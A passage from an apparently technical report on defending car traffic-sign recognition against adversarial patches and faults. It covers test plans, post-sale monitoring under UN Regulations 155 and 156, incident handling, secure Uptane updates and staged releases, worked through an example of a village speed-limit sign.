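Checking authentication codes takes time. Suppose the control unit needs 25 milliseconds to read a picture, and a new one arrives every 33 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond check fits into the remaining 8 milliseconds, but a 10-millisecond check forces the unit to skip every other picture. Collecting 15 readings then takes a second instead of half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres in the extra time.

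The usual solution is to check the code on separate security hardware while the main processor reads the picture, and to withhold the result until both have finished. Engineers should measure the delay under the heaviest load, because an attacker may try to increase it. Pavlitska and colleagues give the example of flickering lights, which could slow down a car's perception, and rate the risk as medium.

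Filters against patches can cause more errors than they prevent. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, PatchCleanser lowered the accuracy of a specially trained ResNet-50 by 4.2 percentage points on clean signs and raised it by 5.0 points on patched signs. If all errors were equally harmful, the defence would reduce total harm only when more than about 46% of signs carried a patch.

Engineers can avoid most of this loss by using the filter only when there is another reason for doubt, such as a disagreement between the camera and the map. If such doubt arose at 2% of clean signs, and the filter lowered accuracy as much there as elsewhere, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 points.

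False alarms from attack detectors can also switch off a function that is working properly. The infrared detector by Sato and colleagues has a detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. If 10 of 100,000 signs were under attack, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 6,700 false ones.

The usual solution is to switch the function off only after several alarms. If the car waited for three in a row and the alarms were independent, there would be about 30 false shutdowns, and the detector would still catch about 9 of the 10 attacks. In practice, the same glare can cause several alarms, so engineers have to measure the rate of false shutdowns on the road.

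Encryption can make a fault more harmful and harder to explain. Many storage systems encrypt data in blocks of 16 bytes, and in common designs a single flipped bit garbles the whole block when the computer decrypts it. A memory fault that might change one unencrypted 8-bit weight from 5 to 4 could turn 16 encrypted weights into random numbers. An engineer who examines the unit later may not be able to tell ageing memory from tampering.

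Error-correcting memory can repair a corrupted bit before decryption. The control unit can also record the location of each fault and encrypt its diagnostic data with a separate key. After a crash, the carmaker can give investigators access to that data without revealing the model.

A security fix changes the build that the safety team tested. If a full set of tests takes eight weeks, the carmaker could have to choose between leaving a known weakness in place during that time and releasing an untested build. To avoid this, engineers keep the security software separate from the recognition software and repeat only the tests whose results the fix could change.

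For a fix to the message checks, testers can run the same recordings through the old and new builds and compare the results. If 2,995 independent recordings produce no difference, the true rate of differences for recordings of that kind is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. They still have to test the fix itself.

Security certification can follow the same modular approach. In *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), GlobalPlatform recommends SESIP, its own evaluation method, for a clearly defined AI component in a fixed configuration. The evaluation covers the model, the processing before and after it, its interfaces, the software it depends on and its update mechanism. GlobalPlatform expects full certification under Common Criteria, a more demanding scheme, to be difficult for AI systems that keep changing.

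### A joint test plan for the village sign

The car in this plan shows the 30 km/h limit and passes it to its speed assistance. Under the rule suggested earlier, one source alone may slow the car gently but may never speed it up. The numbers are illustrative. All tests use the same frozen build with its protections switched on.

| Test | Amount | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 299 different 30 signs on public roads | At most 8 missed or misread, and none accepted as a higher limit |
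| Heavy rain, low sun, dirty lens and worn signs | 299 approaches in each condition | At most 20 missed or misread per condition, and none accepted as a higher limit |
| Worst patch found, covering up to 10% of the sign | 299 new approaches on the test bench | None accepted as a higher limit |
| Malformed input | 24 hours of damaged pictures, files and messages | No false limit reaches the speed assistance, and the display clears within a second of a crash |
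| Penetration test | Two specialists for four weeks, with the design documents | They cannot send a false limit or load an unsigned model |
| Timing | 299 approaches at full processor load | The limit always arrives within 2 seconds of passing the sign |
| Faults | Each planned fault, such as a disconnected camera or a damaged model file | The old limit disappears and the warning light comes on |
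| Ordinary driving | 3,000 km on varied roads | No unnecessary shutdown |
| Full vehicle | 59 approaches by day and 59 at night, for both the worst patch and a fake 80 sign | The car never speeds up because of the sign |

At 95% confidence, at most 8 errors in 299 runs show that the error rate is below 5%, and at most 20 show that it is below 10%. Completing 59 runs without an error also shows a rate below 5%. This is weaker evidence than the bench tests provide, but it takes much less time on the proving ground. Driving 3,000 km without an unnecessary shutdown shows that such shutdowns happen less than once per 1,000 km on average on similar roads.

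Some test runs should combine an attack with bad weather or a fault. Suppose the network gives "30" a raw score of 6 and "80" a score of 1. If a patch raises the score for "80" to 5, or rain lowers the score for "30" to 4, the car still reads 30. If both happen together, the car reads 80, because 5 is higher than 4. A security team testing the patch in dry weather and a safety team testing clean signs in the rain would both miss this error.

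The security and safety teams should agree on the pass criteria before the first run, and both should have to approve the release. If one team changes a setting to pass its own test, the other has to check how the change affects its own results.

### Changes that require a retest

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New training data or a new model | Everything except penetration tests of unchanged parts |
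| New threshold, class list or filter setting | Signs, weather, patches, ordinary driving and full vehicle |
| New camera, lens or type of windscreen | The same tests, plus timing and faults |
| Security fix outside the recognition software | Comparison of the old and new builds, malformed input, timing, faults and a penetration test of the changed part |
| New key or certificate | Signature checks, start-up and rejection of the old key |
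| Cruise control starts to use the speed limit | Everything, after a new hazard analysis and risk assessment |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Patch and full-vehicle tests, adapted to the attack |

For each change, the carmaker also has to check whether it must inform the approval authority.

A new attack can require a retest even if nothing in the car has changed. If a carmaker tested only ordinary stickers in daylight before researchers published the reflective patch attack, its results for those stickers would still be valid. But it would now need to repeat the approaches at night with the headlights on, for every combination of camera and model it has sold.

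## Monitoring cars in use and updating them

A carmaker has to learn of a new attack before it can repeat its tests. Once its cars are on the road, it may hear of attacks from the cars, drivers, road authorities or researchers. The carmaker then has to repair the cars without adding new errors or giving intruders another way in.

### What the law requires after sale

The duties under UN Regulation 155 continue after approval. UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor continually for attacks, threats and weaknesses, including in cars that customers already drive. Manufacturers must be able to use vehicle data and logs to detect attacks. Each vehicle type must also supply data that lets investigators analyse attacks, including failed ones.

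If a weakness requires a response, manufacturers must reduce the risk "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so they have to choose and justify their own deadlines. At least once a year, they must report the results of their monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that their protections still work. If a report or response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, and the affected car types can lose their approval as a result.

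It makes sense for manufacturers to collect reports on altered, damaged and misread signs alike, because nobody can tell which is which without looking at the data. A manufacturer that reads the regulation narrowly might leave altered signs out of its monitoring.

### Errors and attacks on the road so far

None of the cases described earlier is a confirmed malicious attack on sign recognition in traffic. The misreadings in ordinary traffic, such as those by the Tesla in Belgium and the MG ZS in Britain, came to light in road tests, and nobody has shown that an attacker caused them. Researchers used the altered and fake signs that deceived production cars in experiments.

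Germany's BSI evaluated 107 reports of weaknesses and incidents across vehicle security as a whole from February 2024 to March 2025, according to heise online's article *BSI*. In most cases, the attacker had to touch the car or be near it, but 18 reports described weaknesses accessible over the internet. Of the 59 reports that BSI classified by origin, 46 came from security analyses or research. In BSI's view, criminal use is still rather rare.

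These numbers reflect who looks for weaknesses more than how often attacks occur, because criminals do not report their methods. The article mentions no case involving a road sign. However, BSI counts manipulative inputs to AI components and vehicle sensors among the new risks, according to its press text in Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025).

An attack on a sign could also go unnoticed. A driver who sees a wrong number on the display will probably blame the car, and a road crew that removes a sticker has no reason to tell a carmaker.

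### What a car can record about a suspect sign

When the camera and the map disagree, the car can save a short record. For the village's 30 km/h sign, it might look like this:

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Image crop | The sign and a narrow margin | Whether there is tape, dirt or damage |
| Reported class | 80 | What the model got wrong |
| Confidence | 93% | Whether the reading was borderline |
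| Map limit | 30 | Whether the map and the camera disagree |
| Position and direction | Village entrance, northbound | Which other reports concern the same sign |
| Time | Tuesday, 2 to 3 pm | When the readings changed |
| Software version | Model 7 | Which cars may have the same weakness |

A hiding attack is harder to record, because the car has no way to detect from the camera alone that it has missed a sign. But if the map shows a new limit at the edge of the village and the camera finds no sign, the car can save a picture of the roadside. A hidden sign at new roadworks that the map does not show would leave no record.

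The amount of data to store and upload is manageable if the car saves only crops. An uncompressed picture from the camera in the running example is about 3.1 megabytes, and ten seconds of video is about 930 megabytes. A compressed crop might need 15 kilobytes. If each of a million cars uploaded crops of 200 signs a day, the carmaker would receive 3 terabytes daily. If each car sent only its two most suspicious crops a day, the carmaker would receive 30 gigabytes.

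Privacy sets a tighter limit on monitoring. Positions and times reveal where a person lives and works, and a picture may show a face or a number plate. UNECE requires the monitoring to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly their consent. heise online reports that a configuration error left terabytes of location data from Volkswagen's electric cars open on the internet. The data covered about 800,000 vehicles and 600,000 customers, and included names and addresses.

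The carmaker can crop pictures tightly, round the time to the nearest hour and separate the report from the car's identity once it has checked that the report is genuine. The car can keep more detailed data for a few days and release it only for an investigation. These measures protect drivers' privacy, but some evidence will be gone by the time anyone asks for it.

Consent also affects how quickly a pattern appears. If 200 of the carmaker's cars pass the village sign each day and 10% of their owners have agreed to share data, 20 cars can report on it daily. On a quiet road with five of the carmaker's cars a day and the same rate of consent, it would take 40 days for 20 cars that share data to pass.

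### Comparing reports from several cars

One wrong reading says little about its cause. Reports from many cars at the same place, and from the same cars at other places, narrow it down:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Several models misread one sign, and the crops show rust, dirt or a bent plate | Damaged sign | Ask the road authority to inspect it |
| Nearly all cars read a clean sign as 50, but the map says 30 | Map error or a recent change | Ask the road authority for the current limit |
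| One software version misreads similar signs in many places | Model weakness | Run the saved crops through the old and new models |
| Cars begin to misread one sign on a particular day, and the crops show an added pattern | Possible attack | Send someone to photograph the sign |
| One car misreads signs everywhere | Dirty lens, a fault or tampering with that car | Examine the car |

To use these patterns, the carmaker also has to count the correct readings. Suppose cars normally misread a sign on 2% of passes, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of 20 cars misread the same sign is then about 0.7%, so a carmaker watching 100,000 signs would get about 700 false alarms from each round of 20 passes. If it required at least six wrong readings out of 20, it would expect only 0.2 false alarms. In practice, errors are not always independent, because low sun can mislead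 many cars at the same place, so engineers should compare reports from different times of day.

Until Monday, all cars read the speed limit sign in the village as 30. On Tuesday, 14 of 20 cars read it as 80. All 14 use model 7, while the six that still read 30 use model 6. The map lists the limit as 30, and the cropped camera images of the sign show a strip of patterned tape that was not there the day before.

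The map is therefore an unlikely cause. The sudden change points to the tape, and the difference between the models suggests a weakness in model 7. Both contributed, because the tape would do no harm if model 7 could cope with it. The reports cannot show why someone put the tape there. It could be an attack, a prank or an advertisement.

An attacker might also send false reports, for example to make the carmaker distrust a genuine sign. UNECE lists a related attack, the Sybil attack, in which one sender pretends to be many vehicles. Each car should therefore sign its reports with its own key, so the server can count each car only once. The carmaker should also keep suspicious pictures out of its training data until someone has checked their labels.

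### From the first report to closure

The carmaker can handle the village incident in these steps:

1. **Confirm.** An analyst checks the crops, asks for a photograph of the sign and reproduces the error on a test bench with model 7.
2. **Assess the harm.** Cars that never speed up because of one source show 30 with a question mark. An older type with a cruise control that adopts new limits by itself could accelerate towards 80, so it comes first.
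3. **Limit the function.** The carmaker sends the older cars a signed setting that makes the driver confirm every increase. If it cannot reach some of them, it warns their owners directly.
4. **Inform the road authority.** The message gives the exact location and includes a picture. If the tape looks deliberate, the road crew should photograph and keep it, since it may be evidence.
5. **Correct.** Engineers search the other reports for similar patterns, then change the model or its checks.
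6. **Retest.** The corrected build goes through the tests that a new model requires.
7. **Release and check.** The carmaker sends out the update and compares new reports with old ones.

Once the road crew has removed the tape, model 7 will read the sign correctly again and the reports will stop, but the model will still have the weakness. Before closing the case, engineers should therefore confirm that the new model resists the pattern on the test bench, that the affected cars have installed it, and that errors have not increased elsewhere. They should also update the risk assessment, because they now know that someone has used this kind of pattern on a public road.

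If the incident was an attack, it belongs in the carmaker's yearly report under UN Regulation 155. According to heise online, the EU's NIS2 directive also requires many companies in the car industry to report significant security incidents to the authorities.

### Reports from researchers

Researchers often find a weakness before anyone exploits it. In coordinated disclosure, they report it privately to the carmaker and agree on a publication date that leaves time to prepare a fix. The carmaker should offer a public contact address, confirm receipt within a few days and promise not to sue people who test their own cars in good faith.

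Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a full set of tests takes eight weeks, this leaves the carmaker about five weeks to understand the flaw, fix it and distribute the update. A longer deadline can be reasonable if a temporary limit already protects drivers. But an open-ended delay would leave other carmakers unaware of an attack that may work on their cars too. Researchers can publish the method and measurements while withholding the file needed to print a working patch.

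Passing a report along the supply chain can be difficult. Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* that companies often do not disclose the complete vehicle architecture and are inconsistent in sharing the details of their risk assessments. A camera supplier might learn that its model reads a 30 sign altered with tape as 80, but not know which cars only display the number and which act on it. Contracts should therefore name a contact at each company and require the carmaker to tell its supplier how the car uses the result.

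### A secure update, step by step

An update can repair every car, but the update system also gives an attacker who controls it a way to damage them all. Uptane, a standard for secure vehicle updates, is designed to limit what an attacker can do with one stolen key or one captured server.

It uses two servers. The image repository holds the software packages, and people sign the information about them. The director is mostly automatic and decides which package each car should install. Four signing roles, each with its own keys, divide the work on both servers:

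- Root names the valid keys for all the roles and can revoke them.
- Targets signs the hash and size of each package.
- Snapshot signs a list of the file versions that belong together.
- Timestamp signs a notice of whether anything new is available.

In simplified form, an update of the sign recognition model works like this:

1. The supplier signs the package with the corrected model, and the carmaker adds it to the image repository. The signed information includes the hardware it fits and a release counter, a number that rises with each new version.
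2. The car sends the director a signed list of its installed software. The director compares the list with its own records and chooses the package.
3. The car's main update computer downloads the signed information from both servers. It checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates, and stops if the two servers disagree about the package.
4. The car downloads the package and checks its size, hash, hardware type and release counter. A lower counter than before means that someone is offering an old version, so the car rejects it.
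5. The car waits until it is parked and has enough power. It keeps a copy of the working version and installs the new one.
6. If the installation fails, the car returns to the copy. In either case, it sends the director a signed report of what is now installed.

An attacker who controls only the director can choose among genuine packages but cannot create a new one that the cars will accept. One who controls only the image repository cannot tell cars to install a false package. The expiry dates prevent an attacker from showing a car the same old information forever. Anyone who blocks the connection can still keep a car from updating, so the carmaker should follow up on cars that stop reporting.

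Smaller control units may check only the director's signed package information, which Uptane calls partial verification. This makes them depend more on the main update computer. A control unit that runs a neural network should have enough computing power for full verification.

Protection against old versions can also stop a carmaker from going back to an earlier model when a new one fails. Suppose the new model installs correctly, but a week later it turns out to misread signs in snow. The cars will reject the previous model because its release counter is lower. After weighing the snow problem against the weakness that the old model still has, the carmaker can sign the old model again as a new release with a higher counter.

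Uptane does not protect against harmful content in a properly signed package, such as a model with a backdoor, or against intruders in the system that builds the software.

### What UN Regulation 156, ISO 24089 and Uptane contribute

UN Regulation 156 sets out the legal duties for software updates. Its Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), defines software as digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, which would include a model file. Changes to configuration parameters also count as updates, so a new confidence threshold needs the same care as a new model.

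Before an update, the manufacturer must identify the target cars, confirm that the update fits their hardware and software, and assess whether it affects an approved system, including whether the old test results still cover the car. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. An update that requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, may proceed only with a qualified person present or in control of the process. A new recognition model that needs a fresh camera calibration may therefore require a workshop visit.

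Before installation, the manufacturer must also be able to tell the user what the update is for, how it changes the car's functions and how long it will take. For the village incident, the manufacturer could explain that the car will again adopt higher speed limits without the driver's confirmation.

In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new types of mass-produced cars since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Since July 2026, it has also applied to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer uses updates to change their approved characteristics after registration. The agency names ISO 24089 as the closest standard.

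ISO 24089 (ISO, 2023) describes how to organise software updates, covering the company's processes, its servers, the car, the update package and the update campaign. A campaign includes finding the right cars, distributing the package, and monitoring and documenting the results. The standard separates receiving a package from installing and activating it, so a car can download a new recognition model while driving and start using it only after it has parked. ISO gives a car with the motor off and the parking brake applied as an example of a safe state.

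| | Main contribution | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Legal duties, records and checks by an authority | The technical design |
| ISO 24089 | Processes for preparing, carrying out and completing a campaign | The choice of technology |
| Uptane | Separate keys and servers, and checks inside the car | The quality and safety of the new software |

The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that the UN's vehicle forum has adopted a first series of amendments to the regulation. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), would update the non-binding guidance to match these amendments and refer to ISO 24089 for support.

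### Repairing quickly without skipping safety tests

Cars remain exposed during every week of testing, which is a strong reason to release a repair quickly. But a new model changes how the car reads every sign, including the many that nobody has tampered with.

Suppose the tape appears on three signs, and 200 of the carmaker's cars pass each one daily. The attack can cause at most 600 wrong readings a day. If a rushed update makes the model misread an extra 0.1% of speed limit signs, and 200,000 cars each pass 50 such signs a day, it causes 10,000 additional errors a day. These errors may be less dangerous on average than reading a village speed limit as 80, but the update could still do more harm than the attack.

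Temporarily limiting the system gives engineers time to finish their tests. Asking drivers to confirm each speed increase removes most of the danger without changing the neural network. The new setting must still be signed, briefly tested and assessed under UN Regulation 156, which also covers updates that disable functions defined in law. Speed assistance is compulsory in the EU, so a carmaker should not simply switch it off everywhere.

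Temporary limits can also help an attacker. If a carmaker disables a function in 200,000 cars because of one strip of tape, the attacker has achieved more than the tape could alone. The limit should apply only to the affected function, and only in the affected place if the attack is local. It should also have a review date, because an inconvenient limit can easily become permanent once it has solved the immediate problem.

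After the safety tests, the carmaker can release the new model in stages, for example to 3,000 cars, then 10% of the fleet, then all of it. If the update causes a fault in one car in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such car. The carmaker can also compare how often the old and new models disagree with the map at the same signs. It should decide in advance which results will stop the release, and choose cars from different countries and climates.

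A staged release is much less useful for testing resistance to attacks. Few of the first 3,000 cars will drive past a manipulated sign, so a week without incidents is almost no evidence that the patch resists attacks. That has to be tested on the test bench and the proving ground before the release begins.

Waiting between stages also carries a risk. Uptane warns that attackers can compare two versions of a program to find the weakness an update fixes. Once the first cars receive the new model, someone could compare it with the old one and attack the cars still waiting. If intruders can exploit the flaw over the internet, the stages should be as short as safety allows. A few weeks are easier to justify for tape on signs while the temporary limit is in force. The carmaker should lift the limit only in cars that have confirmed they have the new version.

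### How long carmakers must provide support

Under UN Regulation 155, the manufacturer's duties last until no car of the type is still in operation. The German carmakers' association VDA calls this unworkable. In its entry in Germany's lobbying register, Lobbyregister (2026), it proposes a fixed end to active security support, after which manufacturers would only have to continue monitoring.

The motoring club ADAC opposes any shortening of the duty to provide security updates, according to Lobbyregister's *Verhinderung einer Absenkung bzw. Befristung von Cybersecurity-Vorgaben an die Hersteller* (2026). Other associations also firmly reject the VDA's proposal in a joint position published on Kfzgewerbe, the website of Germany's motor trade.

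The carmakers have a point, since an old control unit may be too slow for a better model, and its supplier may no longer exist. But an adversarial patch that fools a 15-year-old car is just as dangerous as one that fools a new car, and monitoring old cars does not fix them. If there is an end date for updates, carmakers could at least be required to send a final one that stops unsupported cars from speeding up because of a sign.
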